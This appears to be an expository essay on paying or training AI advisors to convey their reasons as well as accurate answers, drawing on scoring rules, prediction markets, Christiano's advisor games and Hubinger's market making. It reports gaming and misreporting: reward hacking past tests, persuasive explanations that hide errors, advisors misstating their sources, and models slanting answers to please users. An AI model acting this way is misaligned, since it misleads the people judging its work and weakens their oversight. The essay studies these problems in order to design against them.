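# Rewarding AI Advisors for Conveying Their Reasons as Well as Accurate Answers

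## What scoring by accuracy pays for and what it leaves out

An AI advisor is a system that answers a question for someone who will act on the answer, such as a doctor who needs a diagnosis or a lender who needs a credit forecast. The judge is the person or weaker AI model that receives the advice and has to turn it into a belief, a verdict or a decision. An advisor can also give a rationale, which is the evidence or reasoning it offers for its answer. The most common ways of paying or training advisors use answer-only scoring, in which the reward depends only on how correct or accurate the answer is, not on the rationale.

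Scoring an advisor only on the accuracy of its answers gives it good reason to find the truth and report it, but no reason to help anyone see why the answer is right. A judge who cannot see why may combine the answer badly with other evidence, or accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

### Paying for a forecast, paying for an answer

An obvious way to pay for probability forecasts, giving the forecaster whatever probability it assigned to the outcome that happened, can reward misreporting. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. An honest report earns an expected payment of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, while reporting a 100% chance of sun earns an expected 0.70.

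A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. It is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects most by reporting its true probability. One of the two best-known examples is the log score, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no event and a reported probability x, the payment is ln x if the event occurs and ln(1 − x) if it does not. Both numbers are negative, and the forecaster wants them close to zero. If the forecaster's true belief is p, the reason honesty pays fits on one line:

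Expected pay is p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x). Its slope, p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), is positive when x is below p, zero when x equals p and negative when x is above p, so expected pay is highest at x = p.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the general version for any number of outcomes. It also proves that under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster with more information expects a higher score if the information changes its forecast. Under the log score, a forecaster with no evidence who reports 50% gets −0.69 whatever happens, while one whose evidence justifies reporting 80% expects about −0.50. The log score therefore rewards gathering evidence as well as honestly reporting the probability it supports.

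For questions with a definite answer, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a program or a person gives each attempt a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual form of the reward: a program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with the known one, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model writes out its reasoning first, but the reasoning receives no reward of its own. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The reward is cruder than the log score in one respect, which is that it gives the model no incentive to state its confidence honestly.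 A model does best to state its top guess whether it is 55% sure or 99% sure.

Any reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns more by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the intended task any better. A typical case is a coding model that exploits gaps in the tests to get faulty code past them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) included reward hacking in an early list of five practical research problems.

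In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding a model only for correct answers also improves its reasoning, as it might if clear reasoning leads to more correct answers. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, this way on each of 40 tasks and measured its reasoning before and after training. To see whether the written reasoning affected the answer, they cut it off at successive points and forced the model to answer early. If the answer's probability barely moved, the reasoning had made no difference. To see whether the reasoning was complete enough for an outsider, they deleted the answer from it and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model reached the same answer both times, the reasoning was sufficient on its own.

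Accuracy generally rose, but the influence of the reasoning on the answer fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency for an outsider fell in 17. Both reliably improved only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that many of the tasks did not need written reasoning. When they trained the model to answer directly on the tasks with the emptiest reasoning, accuracy improved by about as much as it had with reasoning. Larger models on harder problems may well depend more on what they write. Still, the experiment shows that reasoning can get worse when a model is rewarded only for correct answers. This is avoidable, since adding rewards for influence and sufficiency restored both at equal accuracy.

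### One number, several right beliefs

A forecasting example shows the loss more exactly. A lender wants to know whether a firm will default within the year. Before any evidence, the chance of default is 50%. The lender, who is the judge here, has read the firm's accounts, which justify an estimate of 70%. The advisor reports 80%.

If the advisor read the same accounts as the lender and also some supplier records, its 80% already includes everything the lender knows, and the lender should adopt it. If the advisor never saw the accounts, and the two bodies of evidence are independent given the outcome, the lender should multiply the odds. Independence here means that among firms that default, and likewise among firms that do not, knowing the accounts does not help predict what the supplier records will show. Beliefs of 70% and 80% are odds of 7:3 and 4:1, so with an even starting point the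 product is 28:3, or about 90%. Neyman gives the same rule in logarithms, as the sum of the experts' updates from the prior in log-odds.

Partial overlap makes things worse for the lender. If the shared evidence and each side's private evidence are all independent given the outcome, the correct combined odds are 28:3 divided by the odds that the shared evidence alone would justify. Suppose the lender and the advisor have both seen the same alarming press report, worth 16:1, and each also has private evidence that the firm is sound. The combined odds of default are then 7:12, or about 37%, even though their separate estimates are 70% and 80%.

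Neyman gives a tidier example, in which a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. They give the same number whether they saw the same flip or different ones, but the right joint belief is two thirds if they saw the same flip and three quarters if they saw different flips. Multiplying the odds would give four fifths, which is too high even for different flips, because both flips bear on the coin's bias and so are not independent given the next result.

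The lender cannot tell from the 80% which case applies. One sentence from the advisor ("I have read the accounts, and here is what else I looked at") could settle it. But the advisor's log score is −0.22 if the firm defaults and −1.61 if it does not, whether or not the advisor includes that sentence. The lender bears the loss when it is left out. Believing 80% when 90% is right lowers the lender's expected log score by about 0.04, and believing 90% when 80% is right lowers it by about 0.05. For comparison, evidence that would move a 50% starting point to 80% raises the expected score by 0.19. In the press-report case, moving to 80% lowers the expected score by 0.44, while ignoring the advisor and staying at 70% would have lowered it by 0.23.

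Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, formally model this problem by treating each expert's belief as a sum of small pieces of evidence, some of which other experts also hold. A rationale reveals the pieces rather than just their sum, so those who come later can avoid counting any piece twice. The paper also explains why experts tend not to give rationales. Writing one takes effort, and a bare belief sways the judge just as much, so experts have "no natural incentive" to explain themselves. The proposed remedy, covered in the next section, involves paying experts for improving the judge's forecast.

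### What a reward for reasons might aim at

Even if rationales deserve a reward, we still have to decide what the reward should measure. The lender's difficulty suggests rewarding an explanation for making the judge's belief about the question at hand more accurate. A scheme could measure that by applying the log score to the judge's forecast before and after the explanation.

A different aim is for people to be able to catch a wrong answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure this by asking raters whether an answer is correct after they have read its justification. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers and, within each group, to cases the rater would have judged well or badly from the answer alone. This way, a rater who accepts every answer doesn't score well just because the model is usually right. Random guessing would score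 0.5.

A reward might also target people's ability to predict what the advisor would answer in another case. This ability is harder to convey than it sounds. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people practised predicting an AI's decisions and learned after each guess whether they were right. Each group saw explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. During this practice, only the group with fully correct explanations predicted better than chance.

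The last is transfer, which means the recipient gets better at answering new questions without the advisor. Teachers aim for this. A later section describes how to test it by taking the advisor away and seeing what people retain.

An explanation can easily serve one of these aims and fail another. Suppose the credit advisor explains that it predicts default for any firm whose cash has fallen three years in a row. The lender can now predict the advisor's answers almost perfectly but has learned nothing about whether the rule is any good. Or suppose a mathematical advisor looks up an answer and then supplies a textbook derivation. A student could learn a lot from the derivation but would be wrong about how the advisor got the answer.

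The same separation appears in experiments. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged whether eight answers were correct, earning a small bonus for each correct judgment. The groups differed only in what came with the answer. The "wrong answers rejected" figures below can be calculated from the other two columns because right and wrong answers were equally common.

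| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Argument in favour | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |

When people saw an argument in favour of an answer, their beliefs became more accurate on average, but they got no better at catching errors. Rejections fell by about five in every hundred judgments, which could be chance. The larger effect is that people accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative". That is a little too strong given their own figures, because the group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted. Their comparison with two-sided arguments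 holds up better, because only the group that saw both sides improved by more than a point or two on right and wrong answers alike.

An advisor can persuade without advancing any of the other aims, so persuasion should not count as a fifth, and training an advisor to be appealing can make its errors harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues tested one open model, Tulu 3.1, before and after a training stage that pushes a model towards responses people prefer. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted when they saw the answer alone. Raters who read the justification caught 72% of these errors before that stage and 60% after it. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores for helping raters catch errors. Selection may explain part of that, because the mistakes a strong model still makes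 are likely to be subtle, and sorting cases by what raters could judge unaided removes only some of the difference.

Asking people which explanations they like doesn't help either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Some explanations showed pictures of similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People spotted the AI's errors better with the pictures, but they trusted the lists more and preferred them. When the task was to predict the AI's decision, people preferred the pictures. A designer who ran only the prediction task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which explanations people prefer when they make real decisions.

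### Christiano's expert advisors

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was looking for better ways to settle arguments between experts by 2014, the year he gives for *Of arguments and wagers*. His essay *Human arguments and AI control*, on the website Arbital, describes the general problem. A user with little time or background needs help in a complex field from experts who "don't care about the user or about what is really true". The user can influence the experts only by controlling their incentives, much as a developer controls how an AI system learns, and wants decisions nearly as good as the experts would make if they did care. Christiano's simplest suggestion was to have one expert recommend something and a second argue against it, then reward whichever was more persuasive. He did not claim that this would work. It works only if people can reliably tell good actions from bad using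 explanations that the experts chose to be as compelling as possible.

In *Advisor games*, Christiano tried to make "understandable" precise. By his definition, someone who understands why a decision is good can tell it from a bad one by looking at explanations, without trying either out. This is another form of the error-catching aim. In the game, a friendly advisor and an adversarial advisor each propose a decision to a human judge, who can question both but does not know which is which. The friendly advisor wants the judge to do well on the underlying task, and the adversary wants the judge to do badly. A method succeeds if the judge does well however the adversary behaves. Christiano's example for image recognition is a system that can convince a blind person that its output is correct.

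Christiano then pointed out a serious defect. Suppose that everyone trusts some algorithm, and the friendly advisor simply runs it. If the adversary disputes the output, the judge asks both for the state of the computation halfway through. If they disagree there, the error lies in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Repeating this step narrows the dispute to a single operation that the judge can check, and a computation of a million steps needs only about twenty rounds. Cryptographic commitments prevent either side from changing its earlier answers. The judge always finds the honest advisor but never learns why the decision is good. The judge has only verified that the advisor followed the algorithm, although the purpose was to avoid having to trust the algorithm.

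He listed possible repairs, such as not telling the judge which algorithms have a good record, or inspecting solutions and disqualifying any that amount to trusting such an algorithm. None satisfied him. He also saw that the game could still reward persuasion. A research team with an unusually eloquent system could "solve" the game by telling the judge to believe the more eloquent advisor, and only someone with an equally eloquent adversary could show what was wrong.

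### When accurate answers are enough

There is a good case for leaving reasons out of the reward altogether, starting with how hard they are to score. A program can check a sum, a formal proof or a piece of code against its tests. Scoring an explanation usually takes a person's opinion or a model trained to imitate one, and a clever advisor can learn to fool either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the key advantage of rewards based on automatic checks is that they don't need such a fallible scorer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that training for reasoning is strongest where the reward can be checked, and adds that the check need only be reliable enough that optimising against it improves the real task. On this view, a reward for reasons is easier to fool than the automatic check it replaces.

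Weather forecasting suits the argument well because outcomes arrive within days, so anyone can compile forecasters' track records and choose between them. Neyman describes GraphCast, a 2023 model that learned from past weather instead of simulating the physics and beat the leading physical models at low resolution. Users hardly needed an explanation to benefit from it. Explanations also take time to write and read, although reading them can save time overall. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that both source passages and AI explanations helped people check answers faster with no overall loss of accuracy.

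Christiano himself has given the strongest argument for scoring by accuracy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that people cannot follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse whatever they do not understand. If they refuse, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

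Even the lender's problem has an answer of this kind, which is to give the accounts to the advisor. The advisor's estimate would then take all the evidence into account, so the lender could adopt it unchanged, and a proper scoring rule would give the advisor a reason to read the accounts carefully. This works when the judge can hand over its evidence as documents. It works less well when the evidence is something like a doctor's impression of a patient, or when the judge does not know which of the things it knows are relevant.

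The harder limit is how soon and how often outcomes come in. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* identifies poor scaling to complex tasks as a key weakness of rule-based rewards, and many of the questions people most want help with have no answer key. A track record also shows only how often an advisor is wrong, not which answers are wrong. A lender with ten thousand small loans can accept this, because it sees defaults every month and mainly needs advice that is accurate on average. But a lender deciding on one very large loan will see a single outcome, years later, and until then can judge the advice only by the advisor's reasons.

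## Paying an advisor for how much its reasons improve a judge's forecast

The lender in the previous section could not tell whether an advisor's 80% already reflected the firm's accounts. *Tell Me Why*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, proposes paying advisors according to how much their reports improve the judge's own forecast. Advisors arrive one at a time, each with some private evidence, and read all earlier reports. Each gives a probability and can also spend effort on a rationale. The judge reads the report and states an updated probability. A principal, who wants the forecast, pays the advisors and the judge once the outcome is known.

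In their model, this payment makes advisors explain themselves only if the judge also refuses to act on unexplained numbers. Much of the scheme's strength depends on whether a judge can do that.

### What a rationale adds when evidence overlaps

Rationales help in this model because they let readers count each shared piece of evidence only once. To measure the gain, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that each advisor's evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose centre depends on the outcome. One unit is the average distance that one advisor's evidence moves a reader's log-odds towards the truth. The overlap, ρ, is the share of a unit that any two advisors have in common.

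When t advisors give only numbers, a reader does best by adding their separate log-odds updates and multiplying the sum by 1/(1 + (t − 1)ρ). The result is worth t/(1 + (t − 1)ρ) units. For three advisors with an overlap of ρ = 0.5, that is 1.5 units.

When everyone gives rationales, the reader adds up the new part of each report. The first advisor contributes 1 unit and the second contributes 1 − ρ. Later contributions also depend on how the overlaps are arranged, represented in the model by a number α between 0 and 1. From the second advisor on, advisor t adds (1 − ρ) raised to the power 1 + (t − 2)α. With ρ = 0.5, three advisors therefore contribute 1 + 0.5 + 0.5^(1 + α) units, which is 1.75 when α is 1 and approaches 2 as α approaches 0.

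To check the figure of 2, suppose all three advisors have read the same document, worth half a unit, and each also has a private source worth half a unit. These four sources total 2 units. A reader who adds up the advisors' three numbers counts the document three times and each private source once. Halving the sum gives the document one and a half times its proper weight and each private source only half. No single multiplier can fix both errors, because the reader can't tell from the numbers which part of each belief came from the document.

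| Advisors (overlap 0.5) | Numbers only | With rationales, α = 1 | With rationales, α near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 5.5 |

With numbers only, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 units here, however many advisors take part. When α is 1, rationales only let the reader reach the same limit with fewer advisors. When α is near 0, each new advisor brings something that nobody else had, so the benefit keeps growing. Rationales add nothing when the overlap is exactly 0, because the reader can add the updates, or when it is exactly 1, because every advisor has the same evidence.

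These figures may understate what rationales are worth to a real judge, because the reader in the model knows the size of the overlap. Neyman points out that Bayesian methods typically assume people know fully how different pieces of evidence correlate, and that they often don't. The figures may also overstate the value of rationales, because a rationale in the model always separates the pieces perfectly and nobody misreads it.

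### Scoring the judge before and after

The advisor is paid by a market scoring rule, which pays the new forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this rule for prediction markets, where people bet on future events by making their own forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues instead apply it to two forecasts by the judge, one from before the advisor's report and one from after it.

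Suppose a report moves the judge's forecast from 50% to 80%. Under the log score, the advisor earns ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, if the event happens. If it does not, the advisor earns ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92, which means it owes money. If 80% is the right probability, the expected payment is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. If the report was persuasive but the right probability was still 50%, the expected payment is about −0.22. A report that repeats what the judge already knew does not change the forecast and earns nothing.

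The total the principal pays advisors is limited. The score of each intermediate forecast is added to the payment of the advisor who produced it and subtracted from the next advisor's, so the payments add up to the judge's final score minus its starting score. If the judge starts at 50%, the total cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, before any scaling. The principal also pays the judge a log score at every step, measured against the score of the starting forecast, so the judge's total pay can grow with the number of advisors.

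### Why advisors still leave out their reasons

The argument for requiring rationales starts with the judge, which does best by stating its true belief because the log score is a proper scoring rule. In the model, the judge has no evidence of its own, and the latest advisor has read every earlier report. If the judge thinks the advisors are honest, it has no reason to disagree with the latest one, so it adopts that advisor's number.

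An advisor therefore still earns as much for a bare number as for an explained one, so advisors will skip the effort of explaining. But the judge forecasts better when every advisor explains, because each one can then make better use of the earlier reports. By the third report in the example above, the judge's forecast reflects at least 1.75 units of evidence instead of 1.5.

The judge can get these rationales by announcing in advance that it will keep its previous forecast whenever a report lacks a rationale, so an advisor who gives only a number earns nothing. The principal must also multiply the scores by enough to cover the cost of explaining. If an explanation costs an advisor $20 of effort and improves the judge's score by 0.19 on average, the multiplier must exceed about $104. At that rate, moving the judge from 50% to 80% earns the advisor about $49 if the event happens and costs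 it about $95 if it doesn't.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, honest beliefs with honest rationales form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own behaviour, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The proof does not rule out other, less useful equilibria.

The multiplier covers the cost of explaining only on average across the evidence the advisor might find. An advisor whose evidence justifies moving the judge from 50% to 55% expects a score of 0.005, or about 50 cents for $20 of work. If it can look at the evidence before deciding whether to write an explanation, it won't write one. The scheme therefore pays poorly for evidence that confirms what the judge already believes, even though the judge might want to know how well supported that belief is.

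Srinivasan and colleagues assume for convenience that the judge has no private evidence. They note that this assumption is easy to relax, but relaxing it can change the advisor's incentives. Suppose the lender has read the accounts and estimates 70%, while the advisor's 80% comes from independent supplier records, so the right combined estimate is 90%. If the advisor gives only its number and the lender adopts it, the advisor's expected payment is about 0.08. If the advisor says what it read and the lender works out 90%, the expected payment is about 0.12. Explaining now earns more even though the lender has not threatened to ignore anything. People who consult an AI often know things about their own case that the AI does not, so the payment may encourage explanation more in practice than in the model.

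### Can the judge ignore a good number?

Once the judge has seen an honest report of 80%, staying at 50% lowers its expected log score by 0.19. Because the judge is paid by that score, it has an incentive to break its promise to ignore unexplained reports, and an advisor who foresees this will skip the rationale. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest appointing a separate, paid judge if people doubt that the principal could ignore such reports, but a separate judge paid by log score would have the same incentive.

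It is more reliable to withhold the advisor's forecast from the judge until the advisor submits a rationale. Submission software could do this, and it would be especially easy if the judge were a language model. But someone would have to decide what counts as a rationale. In the theoretical model, explaining is a yes-or-no choice that the judge can observe, whereas a real advisor could write a paragraph of filler. Some judges also should not commit to disregarding forecasts that come without reasons. A hospital, for example, could hardly ignore an accurate warning about a patient because the reasons were missing.

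The equilibrium is also only "weakly truthful" about rationales. An advisor does best to report its true belief, but any rationale consistent with that belief earns the same amount. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% probability of default, and an advisor reads supplier records that justify 80%. It reports 80% but says it relied on the accounts, and the judge moves to 80% and pays it in full. A second advisor has read the same supplier records. Because the first advisor cited the accounts, the second treats the records as new evidence, multiplies odds of 4:1 by 4:1, and reports 94%. The right answer is still 80%, so the judge's expected score falls by about 0.11, and the second advisor bears the loss.

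The proposed fix also gives each advisor a suitable share of the judge's later scores. In this example, the first advisor would then lose some reward if it misdescribed its source. But the fix works only if other advisors follow, and an AI that answers one person's question is often the last advisor that person consults. The fix also makes an advisor's reward depend on how well others use its explanation.

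In the model, writing a rationale doesn't change the advisor's belief, but it may when the advisor is an AI. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that when language models chose between affordable-housing proposals, asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. A judge who insists on rationales from such a system may get different answers, which could be better or worse.

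### From an equilibrium to a trained advisor

*Tell Me Why* contains no experiments and names experimental validation as a natural next step. Its results also assume that everyone starts from the same prior and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. The bell curves matter less because, although they produce the exact figures of 1.5 and 1.75, the basic reason rationales help is that they reveal more than numbers do, and this is true of other distributions too.

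Two lines of related evidence suggest what a test might find. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used language models to score the rationales in more than 55,000 forecasts from a large forecasting tournament. Rationale quality predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts only modestly (correlation 0.19), and it identified weak forecasters better than strong ones. A judge could probably use written reasons to discount some poor reports, but the low correlation suggests the judge would fall far short of the model's perfect reader.

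The natural way to train an AI advisor under this scheme is reinforcement learning, with the change in the judge's log score as the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120b to forecast real events, using five different proper scoring rules as rewards. In theory, honesty is the best policy under all five. Most of the trained versions improved on the original model, but their strengths and weaknesses differed with the rule. We therefore can't tell from a proof about which behaviour earns the most reward what a finite amount of training will produce. Rewarding the advisor through a judge adds another difficulty, because the advisor can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

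Srinivasan and colleagues also describe ways to run the scheme at scale. A language model, which would not need to be paid, could act as the judge, reading every rationale and keeping a running summary so that newcomers know what others have already said. For very large groups, they suggest a tree in which small groups each report to a local judge, who passes a combined belief and rationale up to a higher judge. The higher judge ignores local judges who do not explain themselves. Each summary saves reading but can drop details that a higher judge needs to spot an overlap.

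### Paying for evidence directly

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that pays for evidence separately from beliefs, so it doesn't need to ignore bare numbers. Participants can submit a belief, some evidence or both. The market multiplies every log score by an amount that shrinks as good evidence accumulates. Log scores are negative, so a smaller multiplier brings them closer to zero, and the market pays the difference to the participant who supplied the evidence.

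Suppose the forecast is 50% and a new document lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.9. A person who submits the document without changing the forecast earns 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.07, whatever the outcome. If the forecast were 95%, the expected payment for the same document would be about 0.02. In general, the expected payment for evidence is the fall in the multiplier times the entropy of the forecast, which measures how uncertain the forecast is. Evidence that only confirms the forecast therefore still earns something, and it earns the most when the forecast is near 50%.

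The drawback is that someone must score the evidence. If irrelevant, false or duplicate material lowers the multiplier, participants can get paid for submitting it. Hossain and colleagues show that other participants make poor checkers, because anyone who plans to submit evidence later has a reason to reject current evidence, since accepting it uses up part of the available reward. They propose using a language model instead. In markets that the evidence itself will settle, participants could also stake money to challenge the model's decisions, losing the stake if the model upholds them. The researchers acknowledge that the model remains a "centralized point of failure". Their market depends on this checker much as the scheme in *Tell Me Why* depends on a judge who can recognise a real rationale.

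### When nobody ever learns the answer

Many important questions never get a clear answer, such as what would have happened under a different policy. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which the last participant's forecast takes the place of the outcome. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If the final forecast is r, a participant who moved the forecast from p to q earns

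r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Moving the forecast from 50% to 80% earns 0.19 if the market closes at 80%, but only 0.05 if it closes at 70%. A participant might therefore exaggerate to pull the final forecast towards certainty and earn more. To prevent this, the market pays the last few participants a flat fee and scores only those who reported well before the close. By then, enough new evidence should have arrived to outweigh any one exaggeration.

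How many later reports this takes depends on how informative they are. For example, if each participant sees a yes-or-no clue that is right 80% of the time, the paper's bound implies that 21 later reports are enough to keep a participant's expectation of the final forecast within one percentage point of its own honest belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the bound requires 149. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the bound covers the worst case, but a market like this clearly needs many participants.

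The proof also needs each participant's evidence to be independent of the others' given the outcome. *Tell Me Why*, a later paper by Srinivasan and colleagues, drops this assumption. It suggests combining the two designs, so that advisors earn money for moving the judge towards the belief it eventually settles on, but does not prove that the combination works. Under the paper's formulas, with an overlap of 0.5 and α equal to 1, all the advisors after the first can add at most one unit of new evidence between them, as much as the first advisor had alone. That may not be enough to outweigh a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that rationales would help in another way, because later advisors can correct a misleading one.

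Another risk is that later participants agree on something easy and wrong. Kong and Schoenebeck ask which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert whose pay depends on matching other people may say Florida too. Their solution also rewards experts for predicting what less informed people will say. A rationale might also help, since an expert who points to the distances on a globe makes the right answer easy to check. If participants all agree to repeat the same number, however, the self-resolving market pays them nothing, because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

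*Evidence Markets* includes a way to settle such questions using the evidence itself. Once participants have submitted a set number of items, the market draws the winning answer at random, giving better odds to answers that more of the evidence supports. The randomness limits what anyone can gain by hiding evidence, but the market needs a lot of it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one participant holds a tenth of all the evidence. To guarantee that hiding that tenth changes the two answers' probabilities by no more than 0.05 in total, the market must add so much randomness that an answer with unanimous support wins only 62% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that whoever set the question can ignore the draw and read the evidence directly.

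### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a related way to train AI systems without known answers. In the basic version, which handles yes-or-no questions, one model predicts what a human will believe at the end of the process. A second model then makes the statement that will move the human's belief furthest from that prediction. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. In market terms, the first model sets a price, and the second is a trader who profits by finding arguments that the price does not yet reflect.

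The trader earns its reward for moving the human's belief in either direction, and there is no outcome to check whether the move was an improvement. A false argument that moves the human from 50% to 80% earns the same reward at that step as a true one. As a safeguard, the trader can earn more in the next round by exposing the falsehood. The predictor should learn to expect this, so that the false argument no longer moves its forecast. Hubinger adds cross-examination, in which the trader can question an earlier copy of itself to reveal a lie. These safeguards work only if a refutation exists and the human finds it more convincing than the original claim. Hubinger accepts that the process could settle on a false belief if people find the false arguments more persuasive.

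The trader must also optimize only its reward for the current step. A trader that planned ahead could move the human's forecast up with half of its evidence and back down with the rest, and collect a reward each time. Under a market scoring rule, those two rewards would cancel out. Hubinger sees the restriction as an advantage because he expects that checking that a model does no planning across steps will be easier than checking how far ahead it plans. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, also presents short-sighted trading as a key intended advantage.

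A comment below Hubinger's post raises a problem with using market making for large tasks. Suppose a human can check the sum of only two numbers at a time and wants the total of a thousand numbers. If two advisors dispute the answer, they can keep halving the part of the sum in dispute, as in Christiano's advisor game, and settle it in about ten steps. In market making, the human has to work out the total from the arguments without trusting the trader, which could take about a thousand steps.

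Market making is also limited as a way to convey reasons. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader, along with its arguments. In the yes-or-no version, a user receives only the probability that they would say yes after hearing all the relevant arguments. Hubinger recognises that this answer might not be very useful without an explanation, and he extends the scheme so that the predictor writes out the full answer the human would give. That answer could include reasons, but the developer rewards the predictor for matching what the human would write, whether or not it helps a reader understand.

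## When an advisor gains by withholding or slanting its reasons

The payments in the previous section are designed for an advisor that cares only about its pay. Many advisors also care what the judge believes or does, like a mortgage broker who earns a commission on each loan. Training can give an AI advisor similar leanings. For example, a model rewarded for pleasing users may lean towards answers they hope to hear. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied advisors with a stake in the outcome. Their results apply to a trained model only to the extent that it chooses its words to bring about the outcome it favours, and each result depends on further assumptions.

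### Claims the judge cannot check

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an advisor with a known bias can still convey some information by cheap talk, but only in coarse categories.

Suppose a lender must decide what share of a requested loan to grant. The right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A broker knows the right share but wants the lender to grant 10 percentage points more. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the share granted and its own ideal. If the lender believed exact figures, a broker who knew that 50% was right would say 60%. A lender who expected this would subtract 10 points, the broker would then add more, and exact figures would stop being informative.

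The broker can still say "low" or "high". If the dividing line is d, the lender grants d/2 on hearing "low" and (1 + d)/2 on hearing "high", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. A broker exactly at the line must not prefer either word, so its ideal, d + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two grants:

d + 0.1 = (1 + 2d)/4, which gives d = 0.3.

"Low" therefore gets a 15% grant and "high" gets 65%. A broker at the line wants 40%, which is 25 points from both. Below the line it prefers to say "low", and above the line it prefers "high", so the lender can believe either word. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule for this case, which is that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 40 points here. Three ranges would need at least 0 + 40 + 80 = 120 points, but only 100 exist, so at most two messages can be credible. With a bias of 1 point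 instead of 10, the maximum would be seven.

The table gives the typical distance (the root mean square) between the share the lender grants and what each side wants, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Lender's error | Broker's error |
|---|---|---|
| Lender ignores the broker | 29 | 31 |
| "Low" or "high" | 18 | 20 |
| Broker always reports honestly | 0 | 10 |
| Lender lets the broker decide | 10 | 0 |

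The broker would do better under honest reporting than under cheap talk, but it chooses its words after seeing the facts and can't commit to honesty beforehand. That limit may not hold for a trained model, because a developer fixes the model's behaviour before it meets any particular case. Training could therefore supply the commitment the broker lacks, though the judge would still need grounds for believing the training had worked.

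In the last row, the lender does better by letting a slightly biased broker decide than by interpreting what the broker says, which is a problem for anyone who wants reasons from an advisor. But this result holds only if the lender knows that the bias is small, and with an AI advisor the size of the bias may be unknown.

Cheap talk can also fail completely. The broker can always end up talking at random while the lender ignores it, because neither can gain by changing alone. Wolitzky describes work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) in which even a tiny penalty for lying, together with some conditions on how messages and actions rise with the truth, leaves only the most informative outcome in the loan example. A model trained to have a slight aversion to lying might therefore communicate about as well as its bias allows. Questioning can also help. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues,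 2017) found that long exchanges between the two sides improve the result when the bias is between 12.5 and about 35 points on the loan example's scale. For smaller biases, two rounds are enough.

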